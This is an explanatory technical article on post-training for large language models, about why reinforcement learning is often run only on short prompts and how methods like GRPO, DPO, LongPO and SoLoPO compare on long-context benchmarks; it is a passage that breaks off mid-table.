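# Why reinforcement learning after instruction tuning is often restricted to short prompts

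## How reinforcement learning follows instruction tuning, and what counts as long

Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually the last stage of training a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, and then to imitate good answers to instructions. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. Developers train these models on very long texts in the earlier stages, but have often gone back to short prompts for RL.

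Alibaba's Qwen Team explains this practice in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which covers Qwen2.5-Turbo, a model that accepts up to 1 million tokens. The team taught the model to follow instructions first on examples of up to 32,768 tokens, then on a mixture that ran up to 262,144 tokens, roughly 197,000 words. It then used only short instructions for RL, because RL on long inputs takes a lot of computation and there was "a scarcity of reward models that provide suitable reward signals" for them. (A reward model is trained to score or rank answers as people would.) The team also reported that RL on short instructions still improved the model's alignment with human preferences on long tasks, and a month later it published measurements of this in the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025).

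Long RL needs a lot of computing and a good reward model for long inputs, and solving one of these problems would leave the other in place. If the remark about transfer is right, neither problem matters very much.

*MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a similar choice with a different cutoff. MiniMax did instruction tuning at 8,192 tokens and then at 1,032,192. It used the same two lengths, in the same order, to train on stored pairs of better and worse answers. It then ran online RL, where the model generates fresh answers during training, only at 8,192 tokens, even though it had just trained on the answer pairs at over a million.

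### The stages, and what RL maximises

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5), most of it in short pieces. The Qwen Team began with pieces of 4,096 tokens and lengthened them for Qwen2.5-Turbo in four steps, up to 262,144. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, keeps the same objective but applies it to example answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token of an example gets equal weight, so the choice of examples is the only judgement of quality. A long SFT example is expensive to obtain, but training on it only requires the model to process it.

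The next stages use comparisons between answers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic version. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those pairs. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The difference between two answers' numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other, so a lead of 1 point means a chance of about 73%. Even on short prompts, this process is noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with about 70% accuracy.

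OpenAI also removed every prompt longer than 1,000 tokens and capped answers at 1,000. Its models could hold only 2,000 tokens in total, so RL used short prompts from the start. Context windows later grew faster than the prompts used in RL.

With a reward model in hand, RL adjusts the policy (the model in training) to maximise this quantity, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

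$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer generated by the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second term is a penalty, in which the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

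Restricting RL to short prompts means restricting $\mathcal{D}$. The formula neither rewards nor penalises behaviour on prompts outside that set, so how the model handles a 200,000-token prompt after short-prompt RL depends on generalisation. If developers put long documents into $\mathcal{D}$ and score the answers with a reward model trained on short prompts, the scores may be unreliable even when the penalty keeps those answers close to the reference policy's.

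### Why PPO's value network is a burden on long inputs

For years the standard algorithm for this objective was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A reward model normally gives one score at the end of the answer, but the update has to act on individual tokens. PPO therefore estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the answer went from that token onwards than expected. The expectation comes from a value network, which predicts the final score from any point in the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last one carries a score. As Wang and colleagues note, PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy and the value network, which it trains, plus the reference model and the reward model.

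When the policy answers a question about a 100,000-token document, the value network also has to process the document to predict the score at each token of the answer. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, takes work that grows with the square of the length, so ten times the text means about a hundred times the attention work. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) dropped the value network in *QWENLONG-L1* because they judged training one on long inputs "computationally prohibitive". This saves computation, but the policy still has to read the document, and its attention work grows at the same rate.

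### One group of eight answers, used two ways

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, the number the Qwen Team used, and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

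| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| B, C, D | 4 each | −1 | −0.5 |
| E, F | 5 each | 0 | 0 |
| G | 7 | +2 | +1.0 |
| H | 9 | +4 | +2.0 |

Every token of answer H receives the advantage +2, so the update makes all of them more likely, including any padding. Every token of answer A becomes less likely. The scores of E and F don't make their tokens more or less likely. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. The advantages depend partly on convention. The other common formula for the standard deviation divides by seven instead of eight, which lowers H's advantage to 1.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of scores among the factors that affect the estimate. The same arithmetic works for a verifiable reward, a score computed by checking an answer against a known result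 or a test. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero, and the eight rollouts (complete attempts by the policy at the prompt) give the developers nothing to reinforce. The Qwen Team reduced this waste by giving priority to prompts whose scores varied more. A wasted group uses more compute when the prompt is long, and groups can be large. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, with a maximum length of only 1,024 tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO did, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The extra samples use some of the compute that GRPO saves by removing PPO's value network.

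Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) would use the same eight answers differently. MiniMax, for instance, took the best and the worst answer to each prompt and stored them as a pair, which here means keeping H and A and ignoring the other six. DPO then trains on the stored pair with no separate reward model in the loop and no fresh rollouts. The trick, due to Rafailov and colleagues, is algebraic. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Since both answers share a prompt, that quantity cancels in the comparison, and what remains is a simple loss:

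$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(H)-s(A)\big)$$

where $s(H)$ and $s(A)$ are the values of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the preferred answer and for the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start the policy equals the reference, the bracket is zero, and the pair pulls on the model with weight 0.5. Once the policy makes H ten times likelier than the reference does, and A ten times less likely, the weight falls to 0.39 (with $\beta$ at 0.1). The pull fades as the model comes to order the pair correctly.

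This makes MiniMax's recipe easier to understand. In DPO someone has to generate and judge long-prompt answers once, before training starts, and after that the model only reads them. MiniMax chose DPO partly because data for long contexts are easy to construct that way. Online RL needs new answers and new scores at every step. (There are mixed forms: *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online DPO in which the policy writes two fresh answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them.)

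MiniMax's million-token DPO also complicates the Qwen Team's explanation. The RL stage of Qwen2.5 consisted of DPO on about 150,000 pairs followed by GRPO, and the team used only short prompts in both for Qwen2.5-Turbo. Its two stated reasons fit GRPO well but DPO less well. DPO needed no fresh rollouts during training, and the team had sorted the answers for its pairs without relying on a reward model, largely by running code and matching known results, with additional human and automated review. MiniMax's example suggests that the Qwen Team could have used longer prompts for DPO had it wanted to.

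### Three kinds of length

"Long-context RL" can refer to at least three situations, and results from one say little about the others.

When a user pastes in a contract and asks one question about it, the prompt is long and the answer is short. Most of the computation then goes into prefill, the single parallel pass in which the model processes the prompt. Anyone judging a free-form answer may also need to know what the contract says.

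A competition mathematics problem, by contrast, takes up only a few lines, but the model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Most of the computation goes into decoding, the writing of one token after another, while scoring can be trivial if the final answer is a number. Much of the well-known progress in RL for reasoning has been on tasks of this kind. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) says that most studies of long reasoning chains have used short-context tasks such as mathematics and code.

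Agents are models that search the web, run programs or edit files over many steps. The task may fit in a sentence, but each tool result is added to the context, which can grow as long as a lengthy contract. The model writes only part of that text. *CriticSearch* (2025), a training method for search agents, therefore updates the model only on the tokens it produced (its reasoning, queries and final answer) and masks out the text that the search engine returned. OpenAI's 2022 setup did not accommodate multi-step tasks like these, because each episode ended after the model gave one response to one prompt and received one score.

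The Qwen2.5 restriction applied to prompts, which the Qwen Team called *instructions*. The models had a separate limit of 8,192 generated tokens, so very long reasoning and long agent histories were not at issue. A developer could follow the Qwen rule on prompts and still run RL with very long answers. MiniMax's limit was tighter in this respect because its cap of 8,192 tokens covered the prompt and the answer together.

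The meaning of "short" also varies. In the SFT stage, the Qwen Team used it for anything up to 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 words. For RL, the Qwen2.5 report gives no figure, and the Qwen2.5-1M report gives a maximum of 8,192 tokens for the stored pairs. Wan and colleagues give 4,000 tokens as an example of a short context and 120,000 as an example of a long one, but the documents and questions in their own "long-context" RL training set average 11,437 tokens, with a maximum of 59,559. Most of that set would have counted as short in Qwen's SFT stage.

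By 2026 RL on long inputs was an active field, but *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still found no standard open recipe that reliably works. There are four views on what developers should do. The Qwen Team holds that training on short prompts is enough because the behaviour carries over by itself. *LongPO* (2025) treats short-prompt preferences as a good source, but holds that developers must deliberately carry them over to long inputs, using purpose-built preference pairs and an added training constraint. Wan and colleagues train directly on long inputs, lengthening them in phases. The fourth view is that developers should split long tasks into short ones, so that the model seldom faces a long prompt. Which approach is best depends on how much compute long rollouts need, whether anything can reliably score long inputs and outputs, and how well behaviour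 learned on short prompts holds up in long tasks. If it holds up well, the Qwen Team is right and the other two questions hardly matter. If it doesn't, direct training is worth the compute wherever a reliable score exists; otherwise, developers are left with carrying preferences over or splitting the task.

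## The view that training on short prompts is enough

The argument for short-prompt RL is that SFT and RL teach different things. Long SFT examples teach a model to find and use material anywhere in a long text. RL then teaches it how people like to be answered, and their preferences about tone, honesty and helpfulness have little to do with length. Someone who would rather read "the contract doesn't give a date" than an invented date will prefer it whether the contract is two pages long or 300. The model should be able to combine what it learned in both stages, so long rollouts would mostly repeat what short prompts had already taught, using far more compute. Short prompts also account for most use, with *MiniMax-01* describing standard-length queries as the majority of practical applications.

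The Qwen Team's pretraining results support the first half of this argument. Each time the team lengthened the training text, it tested its 14-billion-parameter model on RULER, a set of artificial search, tracing and aggregation tasks of adjustable length. After training on text of up to 32,768 tokens, the model scored 96.8 on the 4K version of the tasks and 37.6 on the 128K version. Training on text of up to 262,144 tokens raised the 128K score to 87.6 and left the 4K score almost unchanged, at 95.6. The model clearly needed long training texts to become good at reading long texts, but the Qwen Team claims that it doesn't need them to learn preferences.

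*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which describes the training of a 35-billion-parameter agent, gives one reason to expect some carry-over to long inputs. With a long input, the model has to keep to the task's instructions and format rules while it searches for evidence, so stricter instruction-following should help it use the text. The developers offered this as a hypothesis, and they still ran a second RL stage on long inputs after RL on instruction-following.

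### What the Qwen Team measured

The Qwen Team tested its claim on three models. It reused the preference pairs from its other Qwen2.5 models, none longer than 8,192 tokens, and trained on them with an offline method similar to DPO. It scored each model before and after this stage on LongBench-Chat, a benchmark of questions about long documents. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* gives these scores, out of 10:

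| Model | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 | 0.74 |

(The team printed the 7B gain as 0.75, presumably because it subtracted before rounding.)

*LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongBench-Chat, which has only 50 questions, 40 in English and 10 in Chinese, with lengths from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The tasks include document questions, summaries and code. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 against a human-written reference answer, using a few graded examples as a guide. GPT-4 is not given the document, because Bai and colleagues judged that no model at the time could evaluate answers to such long inputs. They therefore avoided very open-ended questions, for which a reference answer would be little help. GPT-4's scores had a rank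 correlation of 0.844 with human scores, slightly above the 0.817 between human graders, and its average scores differed from the experts' by about 0.1 or less.

With 50 questions, one extra point on one answer raises the average by 0.02. The 14B model's gain of 0.20 is ten points in total, which a few changed grades could produce. The other two models each gained 37 or 38 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the team gave no error margins. The 14B model had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because it closed about 14% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 28% for the 7B model and 31% for Turbo.

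The team sorted most of the answers by checking whether they were correct, so the training pairs rewarded correct work at least as much as a pleasant tone. Much of the improvement could come from better instruction-following or greater accuracy, and a single score can't distinguish between them.

The test is also narrower than the claim. Its longest questions are a tenth of the length these models accept, and well within the 262,144 tokens that the SFT stage covered. It doesn't check whether refusals and other safety behaviour persist on long prompts. The table covers only training on stored pairs, and the report has no before-and-after scores for GRPO.

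### Why short DPO did no harm to Llama 3

Meta reached a more modest conclusion in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3 could read 128K tokens after pretraining, but it lost a significant part of its long-context ability when Meta applied its existing SFT recipe, which used only short examples. Meta needed long examples, but asking people to write them was impractical because reading such long texts is slow and tedious.

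Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to produce long-context training examples. For question answering, it cut long documents into chunks of 8K tokens, had a model write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks, and trained on these with the whole document as context. For summaries, a model summarised the chunks and then summarised the summaries. For code, Meta removed a file that at least five others in the repository referred to, and asked the model to identify which files depended on it and supply the missing code. In the first two cases, the model that produced the long-context training data read only short passages.

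Meta tried different mixtures and found that 0.1% long data gave the best results across short and long benchmarks. If that figure is a share of examples, long data would make up a larger share of the text. For instance, one 64,000-token example among 999 examples of 1,000 tokens each would supply about 6%.

For DPO, Meta went back to using only short data. It found that this didn't harm the model's handling of long texts, as long as SFT had already made the model good at them. Meta suspected this was because DPO involved fewer optimizer steps (updates to the model's weights) than SFT.

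*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach at TeleAI, a Chinese developer. The team started DPO from models that had already been through long-context SFT, kept only samples shorter than 8,192 tokens, and observed no harm to long-context performance. The training was brief, since one pass through 98,273 pairs in batches of 256 takes about 384 updates, though the team repeated the process for three rounds with new pairs. Neither Meta nor TeleAI gives scores alongside its observation, so the evidence is weaker than the Qwen Team's table.

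Meta's and the Qwen Team's explanations also have different implications for longer RL runs. If preferences carry over from short prompts to long ones, as the Qwen Team suggests, more RL on short prompts should further improve the model's responses to long ones. But if short DPO is harmless only because it involves few updates, as Meta suggests, many more updates on short data may start to damage the model's long-context ability.

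Some evidence supports Meta's explanation, though none of it comes from a direct test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adding new knowledge to existing models, found that simple SFT could quickly degrade general ability, while DPO was much less prone to this forgetting. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained the Super model on million-token text and then put it through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT, at 256K tokens. Its score on the million-token version of RULER fell from 79.9 to 33.5. A further 9 billion tokens of training at the million-token length raised the score to 81.0. Mid-training involves far more training than DPO, and 256K tokens is not short, but the drop shows that a model can lose much of its ability at the longest lengths when it is trained at shorter ones.

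Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a small model, performed worse on RULER by the end of preference training. Hugging Face traced the decline to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, and added that its preference examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens. It repaired the model by averaging weights, with 90% from the preference-trained model and 10% from an earlier version that was strong on long contexts. This case is harder to interpret because preference training on this shorter data may have contributed to the decline or may only have failed to reverse it.

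### How much depends on the SFT stage

Meta's condition about high-quality SFT is hard to meet. Bai and colleagues extended a 6-billion-parameter model's context window to 64K tokens and then fine-tuned it on ordinary short conversations. Its score on LongBench-Chat was 3.73, which rose to 6.21 when they added 10,000 long examples to the fine-tuning data. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of short conversations, also rose slightly, from 5.34 to 5.50. The LongBench-Chat gain of about 2.5 points is more than three times the largest gain in the Qwen Team's table, although the models and starting scores differ too much for a close comparison.

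This result counts against the idea that good conduct doesn't depend on length. The model had learned to answer people from short conversations, yet it answered poorly when the prompt was long. A defender of RL on short prompts can reply that this model lacked the skill to use long documents, whereas in the Qwen recipe SFT teaches that skill before RL starts. That reply is fair, but it means that the success of RL on short prompts depends on earlier training on long text.

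Long examples alone don't guarantee good SFT either. NVIDIA found in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) that a single SFT stage made the model much worse at tasks with long inputs and short answers. NVIDIA had weighted every token equally in that stage, so examples with long answers, which contain more tokens to learn from, dominated training. A second stage that weighted each conversation equally restored the lost performance. If NVIDIA had started short-prompt RL right after the first stage, Meta's condition would not have held.

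### The missing comparison

Testing whether RL on short prompts is enough would take three versions of the same SFT model: one with no RL, one with RL on short prompts, and one with RL on long prompts. The Qwen Team compared the first two, and Meta and TeleAI did so less formally, but none of them reports results for the third. Their results show that RL on short prompts helps performance on long prompts, or at least does no harm, but they don't show that RL on long prompts would add nothing.

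The Qwen Team's table doesn't show how much of the available gain short RL captured. Short RL raised the Qwen 7B model's score from 7.32 to 8.08. If RL on long prompts would have raised it to 8.10, short RL captured nearly all the available gain. If long RL would have raised it to 8.90, short RL captured less than half.

The obstacles that led developers to use short prompts for online RL also make this comparison hard to run. A comparison using DPO would have been easier, and MiniMax did run a long DPO stage. But MiniMax's benchmark tables compare the finished model with competitors, so they don't show what the long stage contributed.

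A fair comparison would also need to account for compute. If RL on long prompts does better but uses ten times as much compute, RL on short prompts might have done as well with the same amount. Later researchers ran more controlled comparisons of short and long preference data, notably for SoLoPO, a method for carrying short-prompt preferences over to long inputs.

### Who still restricts RL to short prompts

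The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 reports describe practice in 2024. Among developers who publish their settings, the clearest later example is the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that all the institute's main RL runs used prompts of at most 2,048 tokens, and that its DPO examples were at most 8K or 16K tokens long, depending on the model. Answers could be much longer than the RL prompts, up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models.

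Leaving room for long answers avoids a problem documented in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026). Researchers ran GRPO on a model that could reason at length, but with a window of only 4K tokens. Its reasoning became much shorter, even though the reward had no length term. Many of the answers that scored zero contained no logical error and had only run out of tokens. GRPO still made their sound intermediate steps less likely, which plausibly explains why accuracy fell. This is a reason not to cut off long answers, but it isn't evidence against training on short prompts.

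Olmo 3 might have tested Meta's explanation well if the institute's main evaluation suite for these models had included a long-document benchmark. RL ran for 1,400 updates on the 7B reasoning model and up to 2,300 on a later version of the 32B one. The institute used RULER to guide development of the base models, before SFT, DPO and RL.

Other developers had already moved to longer inputs in 2025. Wan and colleagues ran RL with inputs of up to 20K tokens and then 60K, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists long context among its RL training environments. In 2026 several reports describe a general stage followed by a longer or more specialised one. They include *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, along with two reports discussed above:

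| Report | General stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | RL from human preferences, with answers up to 16K tokens | RL on inputs up to 32K tokens |
| *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* | RL on instruction-following | RL on long-context tasks |
| *Thomson* | DPO at "moderate" length | DPO on research tasks, up to 64K tokens |

NVIDIA's 32K limit in the first of these would have counted as short in the Qwen Team's SFT stage. NVIDIA also kept this stage separate because performance on unrelated benchmarks fell when it mixed other kinds of task into long-context RL.

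The limits had risen much further by November 2026. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five RL runs, four of which allowed a context of 258,048 tokens. The fifth trained the model to satisfy constraints in a single response. In the tool-use run, the developers added a small penalty for tool calls that began after 200,000 tokens, which suggests that some rollouts grew that long. Limiting the prompt length would have done little to prevent such long rollouts, because an agent's context grows as it works.

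## The view that short-prompt preferences must be deliberately carried over to long inputs

Language models often answer a question well when given only the relevant passage, but badly when given the whole document. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (Li, Saparina and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SciTrek, a set of questions about collections of scientific articles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 30.8% of the questions correctly when given the full articles, which averaged about 83,000 tokens. It answered 67.2% correctly when given a list of about 660 tokens containing the facts it needed from the articles' titles, authors and references. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model almost sixty times larger, had a similar gap (48.8% against 85.6%). Both models date from 2025, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

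Researchers who hold this view take the gap as a sign that short-prompt preferences don't carry over to long prompts on their own, but they also see it as useful. If the answer from the passage is usually better, the model can produce its own pairs of better and worse answers, and nobody has to judge an answer about a 100,000-token document. That would get around the shortage of reward models for long inputs. It would do less to reduce compute, because the model still has to read long documents during training.

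### LongPO, step by step

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of the idea in *LOGO*. Given a question about a document, they cut the document into 512-token chunks and counted the named entities (people, places and so on) that each chunk shared with the question. They used the model's answer from the high-scoring chunks as the preferred answer and its answers from irrelevant or mixed chunks as the rejected ones. Shared names are a crude sign of relevance, since a chunk can contain the answer without repeating any name in the question.

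*LongPO* avoids the search by choosing the passage first:

1. The researchers take a document of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, such as a book or a scientific paper, and cut out a random chunk of up to 32,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the chunk alone and writes four questions about it. The researchers keep one at random.
3. The model answers that question twice, once from the chunk and once from the whole document.
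4. The researchers train the model to prefer the chunk answer to the document answer when the prompt is the whole document.

Since the question comes from the chunk, the chunk should contain what the model needs to answer it. The researchers made 45,000 samples for Mistral-7B this way without any human labels. (LongRM, a reward model for long inputs, gets its training data from a similar short-to-long construction.)

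The fourth step uses a modified form of DPO. Let $x_L$ be the document with the question and $x_S$ the chunk with the same question. The chunk answer is $y_S$, the document answer is $y_L$, and $\pi_S$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Each answer $y$ gets the value

$$s(y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)-\log\pi_S(y\mid x_S)\big]$$

and the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(s(y_S)-s(y_L)\big)$, as in DPO. Ordinary DPO, however, would use $x_L$ in both terms of $s(y)$. The change comes from the KL penalty, which the researchers replaced with a short-to-long constraint:

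$$\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)\,\|\,\pi_S(y\mid x_S)\big]$$

The new penalty keeps the policy close to how the frozen model answers from the chunk, whereas the usual penalty keeps it close to how the frozen model answers from the document, which is the behaviour that needs to change.

Suppose the starting model is 100 times less likely to write the good answer when it reads the document than when it reads the chunk, and 100 times more likely to write the bad one. Ordinary DPO would start this pair at a weight of 0.5, as it does every pair. In LongPO, $s(y_S)-s(y_L)$ starts at −0.92 (with $\beta$ at 0.1), so the weight starts at 0.72. It drops to 0.5 once the policy is as likely to write each answer from the document as the frozen model was from the chunk. LongPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the extra text had distorted the model's answers most.

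The researchers also continued ordinary next-token training on the documents and the preferred answers, because Mistral-7B could originally read only 32,000 tokens. Long-context performance improved more slowly without this training. They then used the trained model to generate new pairs at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and repeated the process.

### What LongPO gained

The comparison below covers Mistral-7B after the 128,000-token round. InfiniteBench tests summarization and question answering on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The SFT version learned from the preferred answers alone, and the DPO version learned from the same preference pairs as LongPO.

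| Training | InfiniteBench | RULER | LongBench-Chat (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.82 | 66.40 | 4.10 |
| SFT | 30.03 | 73.15 | 4.25 |
| DPO | 25.56 | 65.62 | 4.08 |
| LongPO | 39.27 | 86.06 | 5.42 |

LongPO gained 25.45 points on InfiniteBench. It differed from the DPO version only in the short-to-long constraint, so the constraint accounted for almost 14 of those points. The constraint also protected performance on short tasks. Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 59.15 to 59.99 after LongPO, whereas plain SFT and DPO lowered its scores by 10 to 20 points on most short tasks.

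Part of the 25-point gain has little to do with preferences. The original model had a 32,000-token window and the test texts were more than three times as long, so any training at 128,000 tokens was likely to help, and plain SFT added 16 points. Qwen2.5-7B is a fairer test because it could already accept 128,000 tokens. LongPO raised its InfiniteBench score from 27.12 to 40.48, but its LongBench-Chat score fell from 5.80 to 5.75. On the same benchmark, the Qwen Team reported a gain of 0.76 for a related 7B model after RL on short prompts alone. We can't tell from these results which method is better, because the starting models differ and LongPO's figures cover only the English questions. But they suggest that LongPO mostly improved Qwen's ability to find facts in long texts, and did little for the open-ended answers that preference training is supposed to improve.

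LongPO did less well in an outside reproduction by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), reported in *OPSDL*. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 examples, compared with 32,000 in the original work. The model's score on the 128K version of RULER rose from 25.1 to 61.3, slightly below the 63.8 it reached with plain SFT. They couldn't get LongPO to converge at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Their own method keeps the passage but drops the stored pairs. The model writes a fresh answer from the whole document, and then the same model, shown only the passage, rates each token of that answer. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

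$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_S,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x_L,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the model is ten times less likely to write a word when it sees only the passage, that word gets −2.3, probably because something irrelevant in the document prompted it. Words that are equally likely either way get zero. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so this signal is much more detailed. The 7B model reached 73.8 on the 128K version of RULER, and the method also worked on the larger models, taking the 32B one from 54.0 to 84.3. It is close to online RL on long inputs, with the passage doing the job of the reward model, so developers who use it have to pay for long rollouts again.

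### SoLoPO and the redundancy hypothesis

LongPO assumes, without checking, that the model's answer from a short chunk is better than its answer from the full document. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of LongPO's data in *SoLoPO*. A model can also misread a chunk, and when it does, LongPO trains it to prefer the mistake. For their own pairs, they used questions with known answers, had the model answer each one 32 times from a short context, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.

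They also wanted to reduce the amount of long text in training. They start from the redundancy hypothesis, which is that for most tasks only part of a long context matters and the rest is at best harmless. They call the share that matters the compression rate. It might be 1% for a question about one clause in a contract, and it is 100% for translating the contract.

The hypothesis leads to their Assumption 1, which holds that extra text never makes a good answer easier to tell from a bad one. With $y_w$ as the better answer and $y_l$ as the worse,

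$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{long}})\;\le\;p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{short}})$$

Sun and colleagues tested this by padding 4,000-token prompts with irrelevant text and scoring the answer pairs at each length. The inequality held for 81% of pairs at 8,000 tokens and for about 95% at 24,000 tokens and above. However, they scored the pairs with a model they had trained with DPO on 1,000-token contexts, which they chose deliberately because noise could mislead it. The test therefore supports the assumption mainly for models that handle length poorly.

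Their Theorem 1 uses the assumption to limit how badly a model can do on long inputs. For the logistic loss in DPO, with the scaling constants at their simplest values, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\mathrm{long}})\;\le\;\tfrac13\,\mathcal{L}_{3}(x_{\mathrm{short}})\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x_{\mathrm{short}},y)-r(x_{\mathrm{long}},y)\big|\;+\;\tfrac23\log 2$$

The left side is the preference loss on long inputs. On the right, $\mathcal{L}_3$ is the loss on short inputs with the better answer's lead multiplied by three, and the middle term is the average amount by which an answer's reward changes when the rest of the document is added. A model can therefore rank answers to a long input badly either because it can't rank them even from the passage or because the additional text shifts its scores.

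A small example shows why removing the shift is enough:

| Answer | Reward given the passage | Reward given the document | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lead of the right answer | 2.0 | 0.8 | |

The extra text reduces the right answer's lead from 2.0 to 0.8, and the loss for this pair rises from 0.13 to 0.37. The lead can't shrink by more than the sum of the two shifts, which is 1.2 here. If training brings both shifts to zero, the lead on the document is also 2.0, even though nobody has compared the two answers there.

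The theorem provides only a weak guarantee. Its last term is about 0.46 and training can't reduce it, while a model that can't tell the two answers apart has a loss of only 0.69. The theorem is more useful as motivation for SoLoPO's training method, which follows the right-hand side directly. SoLoPO runs ordinary preference training on the short contexts and adds a penalty for the shift in reward.

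In practice, Sun and colleagues penalise the reward shift only for the right answer. A wrong answer might be "No answer", which a model often gives when it has missed the evidence. Holding that answer's reward steady could make the model more likely to give it on long documents, and no other term in the loss would counteract this. Penalising only the right answer also reduces computation. Ordinary long-context DPO runs the document through the policy twice for each pair, once with each answer, while SoLoPO runs it once and adds two passes over the short context. When the short context is an eighth of the length, attention computation falls by about 48%. At 9,000 tokens, measured run time fell by 52% for DPO and by 26% for ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The longest input that fitted on the same four GPUs rose from 9,000 to 19,000 tokens.

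### Short, long and combined training compared

The experiments for SoLoPO supply a version of the comparison that was missing from the Qwen Team's and Meta's reports. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 pairs with short contexts, on 5,000 with long ones, and on the combination. The question-answering scores for DPO were:

| Training | LongBench | RULER, 4K | RULER, 32K | LongBench v2 |
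|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 53.9 | 34.6 | 29.3 |
| Short DPO | 43.2 | 70.9 | 46.9 | 25.5 |
| Long DPO | 46.9 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 29.7 |
| SoLoPO | 47.8 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 35.2 |

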